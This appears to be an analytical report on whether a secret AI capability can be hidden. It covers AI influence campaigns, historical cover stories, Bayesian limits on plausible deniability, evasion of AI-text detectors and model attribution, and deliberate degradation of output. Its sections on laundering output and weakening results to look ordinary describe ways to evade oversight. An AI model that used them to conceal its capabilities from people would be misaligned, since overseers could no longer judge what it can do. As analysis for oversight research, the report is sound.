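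More recent experiments also suggest that AI can be unusually persuasive. A June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An earlier study by Hackenburg's group, with nearly 77,000 British participants, found that further training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive. Methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

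More persuasive messages let a campaign leave less evidence. Suppose an operator wants to change 1,000 minds and persuades one reader in 500, so the campaign needs 500,000 readers. If the messages become three times as persuasive, it needs only about 167,000, and the operator can run a third as many accounts or posts. Each post would look no more suspicious than before, so the operator could change more minds without being noticed.

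But a campaign that uses a persuasive model has to find its own audience, whereas an experiment supplies one. Three of the eight campaigns in the table attracted few or no real readers. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), DiResta accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

### Weak campaigns or careless ones

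Low impact in these reports could mean that covert campaigns seldom work, or that companies mostly catch the weak ones. Suppose 90 campaigns are weak and 10 are strong, and investigators catch half of the weak ones but only a tenth of the strong ones. They will catch 45 weak campaigns and one strong one, so about 2% of the campaigns they report will be strong, compared with 10% of all campaigns.

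Several facts support this suspicion. Many operators in the providers' cases named their employers or asked a chatbot to write up their work, and more careful operators may have done neither. The Bogus Bylines articles appeared for 15 months, from July 2025 to October 2026, before OpenAI reported the campaign. The Zurich accounts were persuasive, and the moderators might never have learned of them if the researchers had not disclosed them.

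A large advertising campaign is another counter-example to the low figures. The researchers Marc Owen Jones and Sohan Dsouza estimated that entities based in Israel spent $8.2 million to spread anti-Muslim conspiracy theories in more than 30 countries between October 2023 and October 2026, partly through AI-generated videos. Yeni Şafak's *Israel-linked operation spent millions on anti-Muslim disinformation* (2026) reports their estimate of 800 million advertising exposures, or about one cent each. The researchers could not establish that the Israeli government was behind the campaign. An exposure also does not mean that someone watched the advertisement or believed it.

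However, operators' private records, which cover posts that nobody had caught, provide some evidence that the campaigns were weak. The Chinese user told ChatGPT that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150, or under 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. An official reporting to superiors has little reason to understate success, so the true result was probably no better.

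Anthropic says it stopped several campaigns before they could build an audience, so their low reach doesn't show that they were bad or that better ones escaped detection. But LKM's sites had already published thousands of articles and still attracted few readers.

There is fairly good evidence that posting large amounts of text from unknown accounts achieves little, whether or not anyone detects it. The evidence is much weaker for campaigns that place articles in real publications, buy advertising or hold long private conversations. A very capable model might also help most in those campaigns, because the operators can use it to argue their case when an editor or voter replies.

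### An insider with a private model

If an insider ran a campaign on a developer's private model, no outside provider would be monitoring it. The developer might keep records of the prompts, but the insider could control who reads them. Most of the clues that led Anthropic to seven of its nine cases would then be missing or under the insider's control. A private model might also be easier to train for persuasion than a commercial one, because the insider can change the model itself.

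The campaign against Takaichi apparently ran without ChatGPT, so it is the closest available test of whether platforms can limit the damage without the model provider's help. In this case they did. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. OpenAI found no video from the campaign with more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. Similarly, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a network of fake accounts that X appeared to have suspended independently.

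Finding out who was responsible was harder. OpenAI could connect the Takaichi posts to Chinese law enforcement because the user came back to ChatGPT with a status report. Without that report, an outsider would have seen only some unpopular memes and a strange hashtag. A private model therefore hides who is running a campaign better than it hides the campaign itself.

A private AI capability may stay secret even if investigators recognise a campaign's posts as AI-written, because they will probably assume that the operators used a product anyone can buy or ran an openly available model on their own computers. When OpenAI found that its models had not made the Takaichi memes, it had no reason to suspect a secret frontier model. An unusually successful campaign might raise that suspicion, but outsiders seldom know how many people a campaign has persuaded.

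The model does not come with a trusted name, a radio station or 600,000 followers, so the insider would have to build an audience or use someone else's. That can mean registering websites, paying for advertisements, pitching articles to editors or hiring staff. Jones and Dsouza traced the anti-Muslim campaign through proxy companies in Vietnam. Meta acted against the campaign in May 2024, but it returned that November. An insider who avoids such arrangements leaves fewer people and payments for investigators to find, but also reaches fewer readers.

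## Can a cover story hide the real source of success?

Outsiders will judge whether a cover story or the true explanation better fits a success. The cover story has to account for the result, its timing and how often such results occur. Suppose Halden, the invented grain forecaster, says it pays inspectors to drive around farming districts and look at the crops. Inspectors might well notice a poor harvest, so the story explains one good trade. But it doesn't explain the timing if Halden buys before anyone could have reached the fields, or the frequency if Halden is right far more often than other firms with inspectors.

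### How many successes a cover story buys

Bayes' rule gives the effect of each success on an observer's suspicion:

new odds = old odds × P(success if the capability exists) / P(success if it does not)

Suppose the observer starts with odds of 1 to 100 that Halden has a hidden capability. If a firm with the capability would succeed 60% of the time and an ordinary firm 40%, each success multiplies the odds by 1.5. A cover story raises the success rate the observer would expect from Halden without the capability. If Halden persuades the observer that its inspectors are good enough to succeed about 55% of the time without a secret model, each success multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

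| Successes | Probability of a hidden capability, no cover story | With a cover story |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 2% |
| 12 | 56% | 3% |
| 20 | 97% | 6% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 15% |
| 49 | Almost 100% | 52% |

Without a cover story, a hidden capability becomes more likely than not after Halden's twelfth success. With one, it takes 49 successes, so the story delays that conclusion by 37 successes but doesn't prevent it. A more suspicious observer, who starts with odds of 1 to 10 that Halden has a hidden capability, reaches the same conclusion after 6 successes without the story and 25 with it.

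The cover story's protection can also disappear all at once. After 30 successes, an observer who believes in the inspectors puts the probability of a private AI advantage at 15%. If the observer then learns that the inspectors do not exist, each of those successes again multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the odds jump to about 1,900 to 1. The lie is further evidence, since a firm with nothing to hide would have had less reason to tell it.

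These figures assume that the observer sees only successes and that each is independent of the others. An observer who also counts failures becomes suspicious more slowly, because each failure lowers the odds. Such an observer would need to see about 57 attempts on average to reach even odds without the cover story, and about 760 with it. A cover story is therefore much more effective against someone who has Halden's whole record than against someone who hears only of its successes.

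### Ultra and the aircraft sent to be seen

Ultra was the British codename for intelligence from the most important enemy ciphers of the Second World War, including German Enigma ciphers. In the second half of 1941, decrypted Italian messages told the British when supply ships were sailing to Rommel's army in North Africa. Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, says the share of ships sunk rose from 20% to 50%. The Germans and Italians were bound to ask how the British kept finding the ships.

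The British tried to create an innocent explanation for each attack before they made it. Iconic Machines' *Enigma* describes how they first sent an aircraft or a submarine to be seen near the convoy. The website is anonymous and a weak source for the details, but Teaching History with 100 Objects' *Enigma cipher machine* confirms the general practice of inventing cover stories. It adds that the British could not use the intelligence if nobody could supply a cover story in time.

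An aircraft sighting of a convoy explained the result and timing of a single attack well, but it explained the number of attacks less well, because aircraft would have had to find convoys by chance remarkably often.

Some convoys therefore presumably escaped because the attackers had no cover story, and others gained time while an aircraft flew out to provide one. Secrecy also made the intelligence less persuasive to commanders, who normally received a summary instead of the decrypt. In May 1941, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), Churchill found the full text of one message more impressive than the paraphrase, so he had it sent to General Wavell, the commander in the Middle East.

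An enemy that believes a cover story can still react to its losses. Hinsley reports that the sinkings led Germany to strengthen its air force in the Mediterranean and send submarines there. By the end of 1941 this had cancelled out the value of the shipping decrypts, although Ultra stayed secret until the 1970s. Halden could suffer in the same way if grain sellers believed its cover story about inspectors but stopped selling to it.

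Some uses of Ultra needed less cover. From June 1941 the British read German naval messages and steered Atlantic convoys away from waiting submarines. A submarine captain who found no ships could easily put it down to bad luck. Sinkings fell from 282,000 tons a month in the four months to June to an average of 120,000 tons a month in the rest of the year, and Hinsley cites a calculation that this saved about 350 ships.

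### Coventry was not a sacrifice for Ultra

The archives contradict the popular story that Churchill knew the Germans would bomb Coventry on 14 November 1940 and let it burn to protect Ultra. McIver (2002), in *Myth*, traces the story to books by F. W. Winterbotham, Anthony Cave Brown and William Stevenson. Churchill's biographer Martin Gilbert (2008) found that decrypts on 12 November revealed a coming raid, codenamed Moonlight Sonata, but not its target. Air Intelligence listed five possible areas, all in London or the south-east. A captured German pilot had named Coventry and Birmingham, but the analysts doubted him.

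Churchill expected the bombers over London on the day of the Coventry raid. He was leaving for the country that afternoon when he read the latest intelligence, turned his car round and spent much of the evening waiting on the Air Ministry roof. When German radio beams showed that Coventry was the target, the Air Ministry sent eight bombers against the airfields the raiders were using, kept fighters over the city and activated plans to bring in fire engines from the surrounding area. The raid killed 507 civilians. Hinsley also sees no substance in claims that Ultra was useful during the Blitz. The raid therefore doesn't show how much Britain would have given up to keep the secret.

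### The telegram obtained twice

In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a telegram offering Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the First World War. Room 40, the British navy's codebreaking office, intercepted it and saw that it could bring the Americans into the war. But the telegram had crossed the Atlantic as American diplomatic traffic, which Britain was secretly reading. Captain William Hall, who ran the operation, feared that the Americans would discover this and change their codes, according to The Washington Times (2012).

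Hall solved this by getting a second copy of the telegram from another source. *The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in a journal of the US National Security Agency, explains that the German embassy in Washington had forwarded the message to Mexico in an older code, with a new date and heading. Hall got that copy through a contact in the Mexico City telegraph office. He could then truthfully tell the Americans that he had a copy from Mexico, and the Germans would suspect a leak there. Because Room 40 could read the older code almost completely, the new copy also let it fill the gaps in its first version.

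The Americans then added a second layer to the cover story. They found the telegram in Western Union's files in Washington, and an official of their London embassy deciphered it with keys from Room 40. This let President Wilson say that his own people had obtained and deciphered it. His government refused to say more, arguing that lives were at risk.

The German inquiry of April 1917 shows how the cover story worked on the people it was meant for. The investigators noticed that the published telegram carried the date on which Washington had sent it to Mexico, and correctly concluded that the Americans had not published the copy from Berlin. They then considered whether someone had broken the older code and rejected the idea for three reasons:

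- The published text had no gaps, and codebreakers working from intercepted messages rarely recover every word.
- It left out the serial number and some routine phrases that would have helped to prove it genuine.
- Other secret messages in the same code had not appeared.

The investigators assumed that an enemy who could read the code would publish everything it had. They took the American remark about endangered lives as a sign of treason, and decided that one of the dozen or so officials with access to the files in Washington had probably leaked the text. They thought codebreaking so unlikely from the start that each ambiguous fact seemed to point to a traitor.

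The cover story had several drawbacks. Britain gave up an older code that it was prepared to "sacrifice", in the words of the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001*, and bribed a telegraph employee, who then knew that someone wanted the message. It also had to let American officials know that it could read at least one German code. Britain waited more than two weeks before handing over the telegram, though mainly because it hoped the United States would declare war without it. Secrecy also made the telegram harder to believe, and many American pacifists called it a forgery. Zimmermann settled the matter by admitting that he had written it.

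### Parallel construction in American policing

Police use a similar method to hide the source of a tip from a court. In August 2013 the Reuters journalists Shiffman and Cooke reported on the Special Operations Division, a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) that passes on leads from wiretaps, informants and intelligence agencies. In its documents, the unit told agents to omit it from reports, affidavits and testimony, and to "recreate" its information by normal techniques. This practice is called parallel construction, which Human Rights Watch's *Dark Side* (2018) defines as hiding the true origin of evidence by creating another explanation for how the authorities found it.

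In a typical case, a federal agent asks local police to look for a particular car. An officer follows it until the driver breaks a traffic rule, then stops it and either asks for consent to search or brings a dog to sniff for drugs. The local officer may know only which car to stop, so few people learn the secret even though many take part.

A cover story again becomes less believable when successes are more frequent than chance would explain. Arthur Rizer, a former federal prosecutor who worked at the unit, told Human Rights Watch that if police find 20 kilograms of drugs in a car, the stop was probably not random. Suppose one stop in 1,000 follows a secret tip, and half of those stops find a large load, compared with only one in 10,000 random stops. The odds that a large find came from a tip are then about 5 to 1.

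Yet defendants seldom benefit from this reasoning, because the officer's explanation need not be the whole truth. The US Supreme Court has held that a traffic violation justifies a stop whatever the officer's other motives. When a defence lawyer in Georgia got a state trooper to admit that his stated reason was a pretence, the judge said this made no legal difference. A cover story can therefore succeed even if nobody believes it, as long as the audience has no power or duty to ask for the real explanation.

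Human Rights Watch objects that defendants then cannot challenge a search that may have been illegal, while officials told Reuters that the practice is lawful. Accounts of how often it is used also differ. A senior DEA official said agents used it every day, but a former general counsel for the US intelligence agencies said it figured in a small minority of criminal cases.

Building the second trail takes work, because prosecutors cannot use the tip as evidence and police have to find everything again. In one case the government staged a traffic accident, the theft of the suspect's car and a high-speed chase to hide DEA surveillance. According to MuckRock's *DEA teaches agents to recreate evidence chains to hide methods*, training papers also describe a separate team that reviews classified material so that the trial prosecutor sees as little of it as possible.

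The more people a cover story involves, the more often someone lets the truth slip. An officer in New Mexico mentioned a "whisper stop from DEA" to a dispatcher without realising that he was being recorded. A man convicted in Arizona learned the truth about his stop from records disclosed in a California court. In a related case about hidden surveillance, a judge let a defendant withdraw his guilty plea because the government had told him about one kind of monitoring but not another.

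### When the cover costs more than it saves

In all three cases, the most convincing cover stories were partly true. The aircraft flew, the Mexican copy existed and the driver did break a traffic rule. But a real second source costs money, takes time and involves more people who could reveal the secret. It also limits what the owner can do, since an aircraft can explain an attack on a convoy only if it could have found that convoy.

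In the earlier example, suppose each success under cover carries some chance that one of the extra people involved reveals the secret. If that chance is 2%, Halden can expect about 31 successes before someone talks or the observer becomes convinced. At 5% it can expect about 18, and at 10% only 10, which is fewer than the 12 it could expect without a cover story. In the terms of Axelrod and Iliev's timing model, a cover story that needs many helpers can lower stealth.

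### What an AI developer would have to explain

A developer that wanted to hide a private model could credit its success to a large staff, luck, public tools or a partner firm. Someone with access to the right records can check each of these explanations.

| Explanation | What would have to be true | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| A large staff | Enough skilled people were at work when the results appeared | Payroll, office space, drafts and working records |
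| Luck | The full record, including failures, is close to what chance would produce | Every attempt, and what happens next |
| Public tools | Other people get similar results with the same tools | Subscription and computing bills, and a repeat of the work |
| A partner firm | The partner could do the work and did it | Contracts, payments and the partner's own staff and drafts |

Luck is easy to claim and needs no accomplices, but it is the first explanation to become implausible as successes accumulate. A large staff can explain a long run of good results, but not fast ones. No staff is large enough to answer a 200-page government proposal in detail within ten minutes. LKM's news sites had the same problem when they published almost identical articles within minutes of each other.

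The claim that a success came from public AI tools is the hardest cover story to disprove from outside, because nearly every company now uses such tools. An investigator can try to reproduce the work with them, but a failure may only mean that the developer used them more skilfully. Timing is a better test, since a tool released in June cannot have produced a result from March. As public models improve, the cover story becomes more plausible for new results, but not for results that predate those models.

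Computing bills are less likely to expose a frontier developer than a small trading firm. The developer already runs so many computers that a modest secret project barely changes the total, while a ten-person fund would have to explain a sudden bill for millions of dollars. Crediting the success to a partner firm still leaves the success unexplained. Someone will ask how the partner became so good, and its employees will know that they did not do the work.

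### AI work under human names

Several people have passed off AI output as the work of humans who did not exist. In August 2025 *WIRED* and *Business Insider* withdrew articles by Margaux Blanchard, a supposed freelance journalist. *WIRED* said Blanchard could not supply the details its payment system needed and asked to be paid by PayPal or cheque instead. Another editor had become suspicious when Blanchard proposed an article about a Colorado town he could not find. That summer The Velvet Sundown, a band with four named members, gained more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify, although nobody could find an interview or a concert. In July its profile was changed to describe it as a synthetic music project made with the help of AI.

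A human author would normally have payment details, give interviews and live in a real town. Editors and listeners could check for these without knowing anything about AI or running statistical tests on the text or music. The fake journalists of Iran's Bogus Bylines campaign lasted 15 months, so an invented author can go undetected for some time if editors do not check.

The articles and songs were ordinary enough for a person to have produced them, so the only cover story they needed was a false identity for their creator. A developer whose results no human team could match would also need a cover story for the quality of the work.

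The research centre gave the Russian campaign Dark Clark a stronger cover, because a reader who checked the authors would have found real people.

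## Can AI output be disguised so that it does not reveal the system behind it?

Putting a false author's name on AI output doesn't change the output itself, so outsiders who examine it may still discover that an AI made it, which model made it, or how capable its maker must be. Laundering of output means altering or re-attributing AI output to hide any of these facts. The owner of a private AI advantage has the most reason to hide how capable the maker is, because outsiders who see work that no known person or model could have done learn that a hidden capability exists. They learn little from tracing a letter to a model, since so many people use AI.

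### Telling AI text from human text

Most detectors are classifiers that learn from examples of human and AI text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared such detectors with general AI models on 36,427 documents. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught about 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Carbon flagged one.

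One of the paper's authors works for Pangram, but its detector also scored well in other tests. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gave it the best overall score of seven detectors, 0.982, ahead of GPTZero at 0.909. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero both correctly classified all 200 human and 200 AI texts. That test was so small that a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would still get all 200 of them right about 13% of the time.

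Detectors disagree more on texts of unknown origin. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 news articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 of the 1,000 articles. Pangram labelled 108 of these AI and GPTZero labelled them human.

Texts that mix human and AI writing are even harder to classify. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero's false accusations rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" labels as AI use and accepted less confident verdicts. An applicant's risk of a false accusation also grows with every essay they submit.

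Small differences in the false-positive rate matter a lot when AI text is rare. Suppose a ministry screens 10,000 letters, of which an AI wrote 100. A detector that catches 97% of AI letters and wrongly flags 0.01% of the others will flag 97 AI letters and about one human letter. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, it will flag about 50 human letters, so about a third of the flagged letters will be human-written. Carbon flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram classified as human-written, although an AI may have written some of them.

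A watermark is a pattern that a developer deliberately puts into its model's text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a design in which a formula uses the preceding words to sort the possible next words into a green list and a red list, and the model is made to choose green ones more often. If the lists are equally long, an ordinary text of 200 words will contain about 100 green words, give or take 7, so a text with 130 is very unlikely to be ordinary. But the developer decides whether its model has a watermark, so this method is more useful for detecting use of the model by customers than by the developer's own executives.

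Word counts can reveal AI use across a large collection of texts even if nobody can tell which ones AI helped write. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) used abstracts from earlier years to predict how often each word should appear in 2024 abstracts. If a word should appear in 1% of abstracts but appears in 4%, something has changed in at least 3% of them. The excess of words such as "delves" implied that AI had helped with at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts.

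Rewriting can weaken classifiers and watermarks, as Sadasivan and colleagues showed in 2023.

### A limit on judging a single text

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved that no detector can work well if AI text is similar enough to human text. They measure the difference by total variation (TV). For any set of texts, there is a probability that an AI's text falls in the set and a probability that a person's does. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if AI and human text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

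It follows that a detector's rate of correct AI verdicts can exceed its rate of false accusations by at most TV. Averaging the highest possible rate of correct verdicts over every rate of false accusations gives:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random AI text a higher AI score than a random human text. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. If TV is 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, so even the best detector is little better than guessing.

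Chakraborty and colleagues replied that an investigator often has more than one text. Small differences add up across many independent texts from the same source, so the best detector's AUROC approaches 1 for any TV above zero. The number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², consistent with the square-root limit on weak use of a secret capability.

For example, suppose a phrase appears in 55% of an AI's letters and 45% of human letters, and the two sets of letters do not differ in any other way. TV is then 0.1. The table shows how well a detector can do by counting the letters that contain the phrase.

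| Letters from the same source | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.92 |
| 400 | 0.998 |

This result is of little use to a teacher with one essay but very useful to a platform with 400 posts from one account. It also applies only if the texts are independent and whoever builds the detector knows how AI and human writing differ.

The limit does not yet protect ordinary AI text from detection. A detector that catches 97% of AI texts and almost never flags human writing can exist only if TV is at least about 0.97 for those texts. A future model might write enough like a person for the limit to matter, but anyone who collected enough of its output might still be able to detect it.

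### Telling one model from another

A model's writing style can reveal which model it is. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 texts from each of five chat models. It identified which model had written a new text 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It did almost as well when the researchers shuffled the words of each text, so much of the evidence is in which words a model uses. Accuracy fell to 59.8% when the classifier had to distinguish between four sizes of model from the same family.

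*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler classifier to identify which of eight model families wrote a text. Its accuracy was about 81%, against 12.5% for guessing, and about 56% after the heaviest alteration tested. Pairs of closely related Llama models were harder to tell apart, with accuracy of 61–72% against 50% for guessing. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites similar evidence from code, where a classifier distinguished GPT-4.1's programs from GPT-4o's more than 97% of the time.

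All these classifiers choose from a list of models whose output they were trained on, and a secret model is not on that list. Other methods identify a model by sending it questions, which outsiders cannot do without access to the model. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites one such method that recognised 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight specially designed exchanges.

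In a test closer to an investigator's position, Desai's group gave AI models single texts by 34 models from 11 developers and asked them to identify the source without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of texts from the other eight developers. It named the exact model for just one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same developer instead.

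Text from a frontier developer's secret model would therefore probably look like the work of one of its public models. This would help the developer, because its public models have many customers, so recognising the style would not show that the developer itself had produced the text.

Attribution can get even the developer wrong. The three strongest models in the test attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues think distillation may explain this, because Anthropic has accused both companies of distilling Claude.

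The protection may also be temporary. Claude Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts from the 24 models released in 2026. A detector can learn how a model writes once that model's texts are public and labelled. If a developer sells its secret model, investigators could compare the model's known writing with letters it wrote years earlier.

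### Guessing the names of test models

Developers sometimes test unreleased models under invented names on public sites, and users try to work out who made them. In April 2025 a model called Quasar Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Many users guessed that it was OpenAI's, and it turned out to be an early version of GPT-4.1. That August, users of the comparison site LMArena suspected that an image model called nano-banana came from Google. They were right, but Google employees had helped them by posting banana-themed hints.

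In March 2026, many people wrongly guessed that Hunter Alpha, another anonymous model on OpenRouter, was the next release from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It was a test version of a model from Xiaomi, which is better known for its phones. The guess had seemed likely because people were expecting a new DeepSeek model.

These guessers had two advantages over someone investigating a secret model. They could ask the model as many questions as they liked, and they already knew that an unreleased model existed.

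### Why a change of style cannot hide difficulty

Rewriting a proof in a different style does not make the theorem any easier to prove, and a winning move in a game is just as strong no matter who seems to have played it. If a result is correct and outsiders know how hard it is to produce, they can judge how capable its maker must be.

On 29 December 2016 an unknown player began beating professionals at Go on an Asian website. It soon took the name Master and moved to a second site. By 4 January 2017 it had won 60 games and lost none, including three wins against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. The former world champion Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan to the first person to beat it. Google DeepMind then confirmed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo, the program that had beaten Lee Sedol in a public match ten months earlier.

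Many people had already guessed that Master was a machine. Its operators were careless to have it play about ten games a day with little rest, but a slower schedule would not have hidden the results for long. Even a player with a 90% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row only about 0.2% of the time, and no human had a record close to that against top professionals. The earlier match with Lee made AlphaGo an obvious suspect. Without that match, observers could still have concluded that someone had an extraordinary Go program, but they would have had more trouble identifying the owner.

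Master's opponents also learned from its moves. Professionals began to copy its openings, including an early invasion of the corner that most of them had considered bad. They could use these ideas without having the program. An owner who releases superior work may therefore give away part of its value even if nobody learns how to build the model.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger sample of superior work, 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, some on famous open problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, and that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

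Mathematicians are still checking the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released. OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only one with a computer-checked proof.

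Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that by late November, about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-written math papers had been checked in Lean, a language that lets a computer test every step of a proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but thought some proofs would contain errors, perhaps serious ones. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted had not endorsed the findings when they were released.

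If most of the results OpenAI posted on major math problems hold up, they are strong evidence of a capability that outsiders do not have. But a correct proof does not show how it was found. The proofs would look the same if OpenAI had given its model more help than it reported. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat claims that a single AI agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until other people can use the model.

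### When outsiders misjudge difficulty

Outsiders can recognise exceptional work only if they read it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that some of OpenAI's manuscripts were so badly written that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. A secret model's proof could also sit unnoticed on the internet if it were badly written. Bad writing does not help an owner who wants money or prestige for the proof, because somebody then has to confirm that it is correct.

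Outsiders can also infer an exceptional capability that does not exist. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had actually found existing solutions in the literature, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported. The website that listed the problems called them "open" only because its owner did not know the answers.

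The standard for exceptional work also keeps rising. In September 2026 OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra, which it was then releasing, had made substantial progress on problems open for decades. Anthropic and Google had also reported advances in mathematics, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports Meta's statement that its Muse Spark had helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window. A proof that would have revealed a secret model in 2024 might now suggest only the use of a model available by subscription. Even a proof beyond every public model might have come from any of several companies.

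### What an owner can disguise, and at what price

An owner can disguise the source of modest amounts of ordinary text and code, because many people and public models could have produced them. Larger amounts give outsiders more to examine. The table compares several kinds of output.

| Output | Evidence that an AI made it | Evidence of which model | Evidence of unusual capability |
|---|---|---|---|
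| A few ordinary letters or programs | Often strong, but weaker after rewriting | Often the developer, seldom the exact model | None |
| Thousands of ordinary posts from one source | Strong | Often the developer, seldom the exact model | Only their number and speed |
| One proof of an open problem, rewritten by a mathematician | Weak | Weak | Strong, but a gifted person may get the credit |
| Hundreds of such proofs in many fields within months | Strong, because no human team works so fast | Few developers could have done it | Very strong |
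| Sixty straight wins against top Go players | Strong | In 2017, one obvious suspect | Very strong |

Human rewriting has risks of its own. Desai's group included a small set of stories that people wrote in their own words from an AI's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as an AI's in 98% of them, though Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. The rewriter may also be recognisable. Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of 15,136 anonymous, never-public reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. An insider who has published a lot could therefore hide the model but reveal their own identity. People with little published writing are much safer, since Opus 5.5 identified the writer of fewer than 2% of the texts whose authors it said it did not know.

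An owner can also make the output worse until it looks ordinary, but this gives up much of the advantage. Master won all 60 of its games, while a player equal to its opponents would have won about 30. If Master had been set to win only 60% of its games against players of Ke Jie's strength, it would have won 36, or 6 more than an equal player instead of 30 more. It would have lost four-fifths of its advantage in order to look like a very good human.

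An AI system's owner cannot disguise a proof by making it slightly worse. A proof without its crucial step proves nothing, so the owner would have to publish an easier theorem or keep the result private. Similarly, a weakened exploit may fail to give any access to the target's computer.

Disguising AI output loses the least value if the advantage lies in choosing well among ordinary options. A model might pick the one argument out of five that will persuade a particular official, and any competent adviser could have written the resulting letter. That letter can be worth far more than it appears. It would not reveal the model by itself, but a long record of officials changing their minds after receiving such letters might.

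## How long does a lead last once rivals know of it?

In the first half of 2026, the best open-weight AI models, whose weights anyone can download and run, performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On cyber tasks they were four to seven months behind. These figures are the best available guide to how fast followers catch up with a leader they know about. But some followers copied the leader while others were already close to matching it, and secrecy would have slowed only those who copied.

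### What a rival can learn

News that a capability exists can speed up rivals even if they learn nothing about the method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough leads others to put more effort into the same thing. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, even though little information was public.

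A rival that can also use the capability, perhaps as a customer, can collect its outputs and train a model on them. The rival may also learn the method from a publication, gossip or a new employee. Even then, it has to train its own model. Epoch AI gives three months as an example of how long training takes, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime.

The best-known quick follower is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 but hid its full reasoning from users. DeepSeek published R1 four months later, in January 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, though it did not fully catch up. By comparison, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. Epoch's rough estimates suggest that training R1 took about a tenth as much computing power as training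 o1.

OpenAI had kept o1 private for at least ten months before releasing it, and DeepSeek's rival model, R1, appeared four months after the release. The release probably helped DeepSeek, but outsiders do not know how much progress it had already made or what it learned from. TechInformed reports that OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating possible distillation soon after R1 came out.

### How distillation works

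Developers call the model that learns in distillation the student and the model it copies the teacher. They routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival can do the same with someone else's model:

1. It writes many questions or tasks in the area it wants to copy, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the replies.
3. It throws out bad replies, such as programs that do not run.
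4. It trains the student to predict the remaining replies word by word, adjusting the student's weights so that the teacher's next word becomes more probable.
5. It lets the student practise on new tasks, sometimes with the teacher grading its attempts.

The most useful replies for training a student model include a reasoning trace, the steps the teacher model writes out before it answers. If the answer to a problem is 17, a student trained only on the answer has one number to imitate. A trace of 2,000 words also shows how to break the problem up, where the teacher made mistakes and how it corrected them. Developers often hide these traces for this reason.

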